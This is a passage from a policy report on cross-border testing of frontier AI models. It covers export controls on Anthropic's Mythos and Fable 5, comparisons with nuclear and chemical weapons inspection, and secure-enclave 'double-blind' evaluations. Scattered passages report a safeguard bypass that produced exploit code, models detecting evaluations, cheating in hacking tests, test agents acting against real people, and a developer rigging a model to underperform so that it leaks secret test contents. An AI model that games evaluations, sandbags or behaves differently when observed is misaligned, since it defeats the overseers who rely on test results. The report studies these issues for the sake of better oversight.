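Bloomfield and colleagues want BIS and the State Department to start by issuing guidance that confirms that genuine safety tests don't break the ban on assisting weapons programmes, explains which licences to use, and promises a decision within a fixed time. The agencies would then create matching exceptions in both rule books, so that approved organisations could work with foreign specialists without a new licence each time. To prevent abuse, the exceptions might cover only people from low-risk countries and require staff screening, records that the government can inspect, and regular audits. The lawyers want the same approach for chemical, radiological and nuclear tests, which companies usually run at the same time.

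OpenAI had made a similar request in October 2025, when it told the White House that export controls were among the "regulatory roadblocks to safety testing" and asked for general permission to run CBRN tests. Neither agency appears to have answered these proposals publicly by December 2026.

The case for reform rests mostly on legal analysis and on OpenAI's complaint. Bloomfield and colleagues cite no case of the government punishing a company for sharing test results, or of a company cancelling a test. But the damage would be hard to see from outside, because a cautious company can leave foreigners off the team. Many of the best specialists are foreign. For example, a study that found and helped fix a weakness in DNA order screening had authors in the United States, Switzerland and Britain.

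Export controls also give companies a useful incentive to find out what information their models contain, because a company could be liable if its model gives controlled information to a foreign user. Bloomfield and colleagues want to keep that incentive while making the tests easier to carry out.

The proposed exceptions would help Canada and Britain more than Singapore if the agencies chose low-risk countries by Australia Group membership. Without waiting for reform, a foreign institute could ask its American contractors to apply for licences that name its staff and last several years. The contractors would have to do the paperwork, and the institute could make that a condition of the contract.

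### Who could test Mythos in the spring

The second dispute concerned Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. Anthropic considered the model too good at finding and exploiting software flaws to release publicly. It first gave access through Project Glasswing to 12 main partners, mostly American technology companies and banks, and to more than 40 other organisations. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) reports that the American and British governments also had access, but most other governments did not.

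In April, Mythos became the first model to complete the British institute's practice network The Last Ones, succeeding in three of ten attempts. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer version succeeded in six of ten attempts in May and was also the first to complete the institute's other practice network, Cooling Tower. Other governments could read these scores but could not check how the model would perform against networks like their own.

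Access to Anthropic's Mythos widened slowly, and the White House had doubts from the start. Anthropic planned to bring the model to British banks in April, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026). Trump administration officials opposed its plans to expand access further, as Tangermann reported in *The White House Suddenly Seems Pretty Terrified of Anthropic*. By early June, about 200 firms and Canada's Cyber Centre had access, and Anthropic had offered it to the EU after weeks of negotiation.

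### The directive of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer, and only a small number of Glasswing partners could use it.

Three days later, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to suspend access to both models for "any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States", according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

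The order extended the logic of the deemed-export rule from information to a whole product. An engineer from Toronto working in San Francisco lost access, as did an engineer in Toronto. The law firm Greenberg Traurig believes this was the first time the United States used export controls against a particular advanced AI model. The firm's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned that companies might also have to stop foreign staff from reaching such a model through other software that passes requests to it.

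The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had reported a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could find the same flaws and that every model the company tried could write the same code, including its own small Haiku 4.5. If so, the bypass gave attackers no new abilities. Anthropic had a strong commercial interest in showing this, but it named the models, so other researchers could check the claim if they had the Amazon report.

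Britain's institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the launch. The directive made no exception for the institute or for any allied government.

The restrictions ended in two stages. On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", as Wingrove and Metz reported in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (2026). All of them were American. On 30 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. The letter lifting them, quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), covered exports and re-exports, "including deemed export or deemed reexport".

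Anthropic made Fable 5 available worldwide the next day. Export law no longer formally barred foreign organisations from getting Mythos 5, but they waited longer for it because Anthropic was still discussing with the government which of them could have it.

Anthropic had promised to look for security risks, report malicious activity to the government and cooperate on rules for future models. Lutnick reserved the right to restore the restrictions if the company broke its promises or circumstances changed, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). American testers came out of the dispute with better access than before, because Anthropic also offered American agencies earlier access to new models and their safeguards, help from its staff and computing power for tests.

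OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to partners that the government had approved. The pre-release review under Executive Order 14409 is officially voluntary, but the law firm HSF Kramer puts that word in quotation marks because the government can threaten a reluctant company with export controls (HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026)).

### From the NATO summit to Mythos 5.2

NATO's leaders met in Ankara a week after the controls ended. Before the summit, Stanciuc (2026), in *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit*, relayed a Politico report that European allies were frustrated by the policy changes and wanted access to models like Mythos. At first, only a few countries, including Britain, had been able to run their own tests. Estonia's cyber ambassador, Helen Popp, argued that the models offer allies the same capabilities as their adversaries if the allies move first.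 The subject was hardly on the official agenda.

Britain, the ally with the best access, suffered the next setback. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September. The *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic hadn't given the model to Britain's institute beforehand, although comparable American organisations had received it. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* adds that British officials feared a wider turn to protectionism. Anthropic didn't explain its decision. The Cabinet Office replied that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release only a week earlier, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

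The same week, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 after months of talks. This was the EU's first chance to test the model, which had launched three months earlier. A newer version, Mythos 5.1, was already in use, but ENISA didn't get access to it.

The administration's request to withhold models from Britain might explain the missing test, but the Astra test suggests that not all companies followed it, or that the request came later. Britain's position improved after the administration reversed course in October. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published in December 2026, includes results from a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, which considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an evaluation of its behaviour. Britain evidently had early access again, though this was a test of the model's behaviour rather than its hacking ability.

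Tucker (2026) reported in November, in *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI*, that NATO staff had built and used AI agents in an exercise with OpenAI's help. The alliance's cyber defence work uses up to 300 billion tokens a month, according to Zorz (2026) in *NATO's AI cyber defense work hits up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens*, about 50 times what the international network would have needed for a full round of hacking tests at its 2025 settings. However, this access is for defenders and doesn't necessarily allow a member state to test the model without its safeguards.

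### What testers lose without the strongest models

A state that wants to test only its own developer's model still needs the strongest foreign ones for comparison. Suppose Canada builds a practice network with 30 steps, and a Cohere model gets stuck at step 12. If Mythos gets stuck there too, the network may be faulty or unrealistically hard. If Mythos reaches the end, the network works and Cohere's model is far behind. Without a strong model like Mythos, the testers can't easily tell which is true, and Britain's published scores would help only if Canada used the same network and settings.

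The comparison also matters for policy because a domestic model that can find a certain kind of software flaw adds little danger if criminals can already get the same help elsewhere, but a lot if no other available model can do it. Anthropic made this argument about Fable 5 by running the same task on weaker models. A government can run the same comparison only if it has the models.

An ordinary subscription isn't enough for a foreign tester to measure what Fable 5, Anthropic's newest public model, can do in hacking or biology. When a user asks about these subjects, Fable 5's safeguards often pass the request to an older model, Opus 4.8, so the tester might measure the older model without realizing it. To test Fable 5 itself, they need a version with the safeguards off, which Anthropic has to agree to provide.

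A model like Mythos can also do part of a hacking specialist's work. Anthropic considers Mythos 5 better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. An institute could ask it to look for accidental shortcuts in a practice network, or to check whether a flaw reported by a domestic model is real. Some evidence from NATO suggests that this kind of checking works. The software's maintainers confirmed 95% of the AI-flagged problems they assessed, though this figure doesn't measure how many problems the models missed.

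This may be the most valuable kind of access for a small country that can't hire ten experienced attackers. The country would still need a few to decide whether the practice network resembles a real target and to notice when the assistant is wrong. UK AISI found cheating in all its hacking evaluations, so staff would also need to watch a model that helps run the tests. Another difficulty is that the institute might have to send secret questions to an American company's computers.

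The alternative is to use the somewhat weaker models that anyone can download, since no government can switch off a copy that an institute already has. An institute could use one for both comparison and assistance, but it would then underestimate what the best attackers can do by a few months of progress.

### Washington's reasons and the allies' objections

The American government feared that military or intelligence services in China, Russia and elsewhere could misuse the models. On the day Lutnick lifted the controls, the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, compared the abilities of the most advanced models to nuclear weapons. Officials also knew that Mythos had found vulnerabilities in their own classified systems. If they believed a bypass could give any user those abilities, a quick, very broad order was understandable, because a narrow one would have required Anthropic to check millions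 of passports.

This reasoning is much weaker for allied institutes. They have a small number of known staff, and Anthropic could have restored their access within days. Each institute is another place from which an adversary might steal access, but so is each American company that the government approved on 26 June. The directive treated a British government tester and a Russian intelligence officer alike, whereas the older rules on biological information at least distinguish an Australia Group member from Russia.

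Some people in both countries think Washington doesn't want foreign institutes to have this role. After the Mythos 5.1 report, Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute argued that the United States increasingly sees its lead in AI as a security asset. From that point of view, a British-led network with early access to American models could look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. McBride thinks a British strategy that relies on the institute beyond the next two years "is unserious".

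The European Commission first responded to the directive by saying that such measures should not discriminate against international partners, according to a Reuters report relayed in VPN Central's *U.S. Export Control Directive Forces Anthropic to Disable Claude Fable 5*. Some European lawmakers called the American power a "kill switch" and wanted the EU to depend less on American AI. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues that excluding foreign institutes reduces the evidence available to everyone and weakens cooperation that the United States would need in a shared crisis. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called the missing Mythos 5.1 test a "worrying precedent". An American company that leaves out Britain's institute may lose the most thorough outside test it could get.

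*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, by a researcher at the British defence institute RUSI, objects mainly to the lack of published criteria, which leaves outsiders not knowing what makes someone a trusted partner or how to appeal. The EU's powers to examine models, by contrast, come from a public law. Under that law, the AI Office can now demand access to a model that Washington has forbidden foreigners to use, which could leave a company facing conflicting orders. Such a conflict has not yet been tested, but an American company would probably obey the US government, which can close its headquarters.

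A middle power could ask Washington for something like the Australia Group arrangement, with a list of allied institutes whose vetted testers would keep access when the government restricts a model. This would suit American interests better than a general exemption because the list would be short and the government could remove an institute from it. The list wouldn't protect an ally from a political quarrel with Washington or oblige an American company to share a model. Anthropic didn't share Mythos 5.1 with Britain even though the June controls were no longer in force.

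## Weapons inspection and tests that keep secrets hidden

Export controls and secrecy laws limit what one state can tell another about a dangerous model. Arms inspectors have a similar problem, because they check compliance with treaties on weapons whose details they are not allowed to know. Some of their methods let states help make judgements that depend on secrets they don't have, and computer scientists have begun to build similar methods for AI tests.

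### Norway and Britain dismantle a pretend bomb

In 2007 Britain and Norway began to study how a state without nuclear weapons could check that a nuclear-armed state had dismantled a warhead. No nuclear-armed state had worked on this with a non-nuclear state before. The researchers came from Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment and four Norwegian laboratories. VERTIC, a nonprofit that specialises in verifying treaties, observed the work.

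The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbade the British to teach the Norwegians anything about weapon design, even by accident. Norway and the United Kingdom (2010) describe how the planners reduced this danger by swapping roles. Norway played "Torland", a nuclear power that was dismantling its last ten Odin bombs. Britain played "Luvania", a non-nuclear state that Torland had invited to check the dismantling of one of them. The exercises took place in Norway, in a mock weapons complex with generic features. The Odin bomb contained cobalt-60, a radioactive material with medical and industrial uses, instead of plutonium. This arrangement let the Norwegian hosts practise guarding secrets without having any real ones.

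The British team first visited in December 2008 and returned in June 2009 to follow the dismantling, which took several days. Before the inspectors entered the secure area, the hosts took their phones and watches and gave them numbered notepads, which the hosts read afterwards. The hosts also covered sensitive equipment with shrouds. The inspectors sealed containers and rooms and added glitter in glue to each seal. The glitter formed a random pattern, so the inspectors could compare photographs to see whether anyone had replaced a seal.

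### The information barrier

The inspectors weren't allowed to look inside the container that supposedly held the bomb's core, so the two countries built a device called an information barrier to check its contents. A detector records the energies of the gamma rays coming from the container, which differ from one radioactive material to another. A small computer compares them with the energies expected from the material the host has declared. It turns on a green light if it finds enough of that material and a red light if it doesn't, then deletes the measurements. The inspectors used the device four times in June 2009 and got a green light each time.

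A coloured light is useful only if both sides trust it. The host might worry that the device secretly stores the measurements, and the inspectors might worry that it turns green whatever is in the box. Britain and Norway therefore designed the device together from ordinary electronic parts, which inspectors could ask to exchange and take away for checking. They later wrote the software in two programming languages to see which version both sides could verify more easily.

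Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) describes a more advanced version that could recognise weapons-grade plutonium in a laboratory. A state may want to hide the exact composition of its plutonium, so the device checks only whether the ratio of two forms, plutonium-239 to plutonium-240, is above an agreed threshold. The researchers tested it on plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland in 2012 and on standard samples of known composition in 2014. This let them estimate how often it would show the wrong light. They still regarded it as a research tool that would be hard to use in a real inspection.

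### What the two sides found difficult

In 2009 a green light confirmed that the container held the declared material, but a fake bomb containing the same material would also have passed. The researchers call this the initialisation problem. Inspectors can reliably follow an object from room to room and still not know whether it was a weapon to begin with. The hosts supplied documents about the bomb's history, but such documents have limited value unless measurements support them. Neither country had solved the problem by 2015.

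The hosts also had trouble deciding what they could safely reveal, because each of the inspectors' requests might be harmless while the answers together might give away a secret. The same aggregation problem affects sets of test questions. Norway and the United Kingdom suggest that a host could agree to requests only in principle until it has seen all of them. Some seals also peeled off painted walls, and the inspectors sometimes outnumbered their escorts, which would have let them take measurements unsupervised.

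In December 2010 the countries swapped roles again. Norway inspected a part of the Atomic Weapons Establishment that had nothing to do with dismantling real warheads, and the British hosts had instructions to put security first. They provided no building plans, wouldn't explain how the containers were made and used ambiguous terms. The Norwegians left with an incomplete picture of the site and couldn't plan how to use the information barrier, because they didn't know enough about the building to rule out ways of fooling the detector. Inspectors evidently need a good deal of open information about the surroundings before they can rely on a measurement that keeps its data hidden.

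After these exercises, King's College London helped the two governments study what inspectors mean when they report high confidence. Its researchers define confidence as a judgement based on evidence, and trust as a belief about the other side's intentions. Both teams reported high confidence at the end of the week in 2009 despite obvious weaknesses in the methods, but they had become friendlier by then, so some of that confidence was probably trust.

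Norway gained practical experience from the project, and the British found that the Norwegians challenged some of their long-held opinions. Sweden and the United States joined them to continue the work in the Quad Nuclear Verification Partnership. According to NTI's *Risky Business*, the partnership held an exercise called LETTERPRESS at a British air force base in 2017.

### Chemical laboratories in 24 countries

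The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which checks compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention, spreads its expertise much more widely. When a sample needs outside analysis, the OPCW sends it to national laboratories that have earned "designated laboratory" status. OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026) lists 29 of them in 24 countries. They include Spiez and the French procurement agency's CBRN centre. Brazil, Iran, Pakistan and Singapore each have one.

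A laboratory in any member state can apply. It needs an accredited quality system and either three As or two As and a B in its last three proficiency tests. After that, it normally has to take a test every calendar year. Under the OPCW's original 1997 criteria, laboratories had 15 days to analyse the samples and report, and had to use at least two analytical techniques for each identification. Atas says in a presentation on the tests that a laboratory receives six samples and that reference databases often lack one or two of the chemicals. A laboratory fails the test if it reports a relevant chemical that isn't there.

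Even experienced laboratories can lose their status. Four of the 29 were under suspension in March 2026, and the published grades suggest they were in India, Japan, Poland and Romania. A suspended laboratory can't receive real samples from the organisation. OPCW's *Designated Laboratories* describes a scheme that helps weaker laboratories and newcomers by pairing them with other laboratories and exchanging staff for training.

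The convention requires at least two designated laboratories to analyse any sample that leaves the inspection site, so the organisation divides it between them. According to the Livermore weapons laboratory's *Sample Proficiency Test exercise*, each laboratory gets three unmarked containers, which hold the real sample, a control and a blank. A chemist who expected to find nerve agent, or whose government wanted it found, could be caught out by reporting it in the wrong container. The organisation also keeps secret which laboratories work on which case, which should protect them from some political pressure.

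AI institutes could borrow this kind of test. A coordinator might make three copies of a model that anyone can download, then train one in an obscure but harmless skill, train another on unrelated text and leave the third unchanged. Each institute would get the copies without labels and have 15 days to say which one had the skill and how strong the skill was. Institutes that missed the skill, or attributed it to the wrong copy, would need more practice before anyone relied on their results. This would test whether they can find a hidden ability, which public question sets don't do very well.

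The designated laboratories are also a good place to find chemists who can grade a model's answers. Nine EU countries have one, so the AI Office could ask them for the chemistry expertise its CBRN contractors seem to lack. Of the nine countries that belong to the AI institutes' network in their own right, only Canada and Kenya have no laboratory on the list. The absence of Canada's Suffield laboratory doesn't show that its chemists are less able, since the status covers only the analysis of samples. For the same reason, a designated laboratory's chemists may be excellent at recognising an agent but less sure whether a model's advice on making it would work.

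### Weapons experts on loan

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has added weapons specialists from nuclear-armed states to its teams when its own inspectors lacked the expertise. Its regular inspectors mainly check that states don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, so they know a lot about accounting for material but much less about bomb design. The agency used outside specialists to uncover Iraq's weapons programme after the 1991 Gulf War, and in 1993 to check South Africa's announcement that it had built six bombs and taken them apart.

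The specialists could judge a design document or a workshop's records and tell their colleagues how far the programme had progressed, without explaining the physics behind every conclusion. Other member states took part in the agency's decision without receiving the secrets, but they had to accept a judgement few of them could check. Between 1996 and 2002 the agency also worked with the United States and Russia on ways to inspect material from weapons without revealing its classified form.

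A middle power could ask for something similar. A British weapons scientist might spend a week at a Canadian or German institute reading a model's answers, then say whether any were worrying. Unlike an information barrier, the scientist could ask follow-up questions when an answer looked odd. But Britain would decide what its scientist could say, and would learn a good deal about the model.

### How a secure enclave could run a secret test

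A secure enclave is protected computer hardware that runs a program on data which the machine's owner can't read. It could let one state use its secret questions on another country's private model. Suppose the British institute has a secret set of multiple-choice questions on chemistry, and Mistral has an unreleased model. Under the method in Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, the test would go roughly as follows:

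1. The institute and Mistral agree on what the test will do and what result it will release. They can exchange mock versions, such as fake questions in the right format and a dummy model, so that their engineers can get the software working.
2. One of them rents an enclave from a cloud company. That party pays and can switch the machine off, but has no other special powers.
3. The chip produces a signed digital fingerprint of the software on the machine. Both parties compare it with the fingerprint they expect. The signature relies on a secret number that the manufacturer put in the chip, so the cloud company can't forge it.
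4. Mistral sends its model and the institute sends its questions and answer key, all encrypted. They can be read only inside the enclave.
5. Each party reviews and approves the other's code. If some of it is secret, software checks that the hidden part uses only basic operations that can't send data out.
6. The program puts the questions to the model, marks the answers and releases the agreed result. The enclave then shuts down and destroys its temporary encryption key.

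The enclave does the same job as the information barrier, and its result corresponds to the barrier's coloured light. Both parties still have to trust that the cloud company and the chip manufacturer won't work together against them. The main manufacturers of this hardware, Intel, AMD and Nvidia, are American. A European government that wanted to hide its questions from the US government might prefer a European cloud company, so that no single government had authority over both companies.

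A simpler solution is to give both the questions and the model to a neutral laboratory that everyone trusts. *TRUCE* (2024), a proposal for private testing, compares this with using an enclave. The laboratory could run the test on ordinary computers, but it would hold both sides' secrets, and a spy or a careless employee could expose them.

### The trials in 2024 and 2026

OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, tried the method in 2024 with staff from the British institute and Anthropic. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that they used harmless stand-ins for both secrets. GPT-2, an old OpenAI model that anyone can download, replaced Anthropic's private models, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public biology data set, replaced the institute's secret questions.

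The session lasted 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the result took only 1 minute and 11 seconds, or about 4% of the time. People spent the rest preparing, checking and approving the test. The pilot showed that two organisations could complete the procedure, but not that either would trust it with a real secret. The researchers hadn't yet found a way to hide the model's internal structure.

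In August, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced a trial that used a private Google DeepMind model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller models. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, tested it with unpublished questions from the industry group MLCommons, some of them about CBRN weapons and cyberattacks. Singapore's institute then ran its own private questions about content that would be harmful in Singapore. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google couldn't see the questions or the answers, and the testers couldn't see the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves.

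This was much closer to a real test between states, but the protection had gaps. Removing Google's proprietary code would have taken too much engineering, so the testers couldn't inspect everything that ran in the enclave, which AVERI knew and accepted. Google also owned the cloud, and its services signed and verified the report on the enclave's software. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that this required more trust in Google. This arrangement may be acceptable for questions about harmful content, but a government with secret questions on nerve agents should insist on checking the software itself.

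In the trial, AVERI's staff also saw more than a score, because they read and judged the model's answers. That makes sense when the testers own the questions. If Britain tested Mistral's model this way, British chemists could read every answer and tell the French only the verdict.

Scale is another obstacle. The Google trial ran on one Nvidia H100 chip, but the largest models need many chips working together, and the timing of messages between them might leak information about the model. The enclave slows computing by less than 5%. Legal agreements and code reviews are a much greater burden, so governments have reason to agree on a standard procedure before they need it. NIST is also working with OpenMined on tests that protect both developers and the owners of sensitive data, and plans to use the results in voluntary standards.

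### How much a result gives away

A result with *n* possible values can reveal at most log₂ *n* bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Suppose a test has 200 true-or-false statements. The developer can see the statements, but the answer key is secret.

| What the enclave releases | Possible results | Most it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | 2 | 1 bit |
| Total score from 0 to 200 | 201 | 7.7 bits |
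| Pass or fail in each of ten runs | 1,024 | 10 bits |
| A mark for each statement | 2²⁰⁰ | 200 bits |

If the developer receives a mark for each true-or-false statement, it can work out the whole answer key at once, because it knows its model's answers and can reverse the ones marked wrong. A single pass or fail for the whole test reveals almost nothing about any one statement.

A developer that can repeat the test can still work out the key. It first finds a set of answers that only just passes, then changes one answer and runs the test again. If the new set fails, the original answer was right, and if it passes, the original was wrong. By doing this for every statement, the developer gets all 200 answers from verdicts alone. Total scores could reveal the key much faster, but this would still take at least 27 runs, because the key has 200 bits and 26 scores can carry only 199.

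Hiding the statements makes this attack much harder, but a dishonest developer could build a model that deliberately answers badly whenever it sees the name of a certain substance. A "fail" would then suggest that the substance is in the test. This is only one bit of information, but the developer chose which one, and it might be what a weapons programme wants to know. The owner of the questions should therefore limit the number of runs and release every result after the same delay, so that the timing reveals nothing.

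A minister who sees only "pass" can't tell how close the model was to failing. With 200 questions, chance alone can move a score by about seven percentage points in either direction, and a model whose true ability is right at the pass mark would pass about half the time. Reporting one of three results, such as low, borderline or high, would be considerably more useful and would still reveal at most 1.6 bits of information.

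### What a score leaves out

Specialists learn much of what they know about a model by asking follow-up questions. A chemist who sees a strange answer wants to find out where it came from, or whether the model would correct itself. An enclave can run a second set of questions, but both parties have to approve any new code, and the state that borrowed the test can't suggest useful questions if it hasn't seen the answers.

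The borrower also has to trust the answer key. The enclave proves that the agreed program ran, but not that the key is correct. Britain and Norway checked their barrier on plutonium of known composition, and a borrower could similarly run the secret test on an old, weak model and on one that experts already consider strong in chemistry. If both got the same score, something would be wrong with the test. If the stronger model scored higher by a plausible margin, that would be reassuring, though it wouldn't show that every answer in the key was right.

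A score also doesn't explain why a model did badly. The Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute advises evaluators to share enough about their methods for others to interpret the results and see their limits. A developer needs even more detail to fix a fault. OpenAI could repair GPT-6.2 Astra's refusals because SecureBio had told it which kind of request the model was answering. With only a failing result, OpenAI would have had to guess what to fix.

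Realistic hacking tests are hard to run in a sealed enclave, because an enclave with an open internet connection couldn't guarantee that the questions stayed inside. UK AISI gave its AI agents internet access to imitate an attacker's tools, and some of them acted against real people. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute paused its riskiest hacking tests and resumed most of its work in the autumn, after tightening internet access and adding live monitoring. Testers could avoid the open connection by running a practice network inside the enclave, but they would lose some realism.

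### How far a model resembles a warhead

A warhead is a fixed object, and the two sides can agree in advance which property to measure. Its ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 is the same no matter who measures it or how often. But a model's measured ability depends on how testers question it, and the model may fail a task on one attempt and solve it on the next, as in the international network's hacking tests. Two governments that want to use an enclave therefore have to agree on the wording of the questions, the number of attempts, the tools and the computing limit, as well as the pass mark. If they choose badly, the released result won't show the mistake.

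Unlike a warhead, a model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently. A pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 often seemed to suspect that it was being tested. The information barrier confirmed that something the host had declared was present, whereas an AI test is usually meant to show that a dangerous ability is absent. That is harder, because a low score may only mean that the testers prompted the model badly.

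One advantage of inspecting AI models is that a digital fingerprint identifies a file more precisely than any seal or photograph identifies a warhead, so testers can establish exactly which model they examined. *Attestable Audits* (Beresford, 2025) proposes a system that publishes verified test results in a public register, where users can check whether the model they are talking to is the one that passed. This solves only part of the initialisation problem, because a company could still submit a weaker model and keep a stronger one for its own use. Inspectors could learn nothing about the stronger model from the weaker one's fingerprint.
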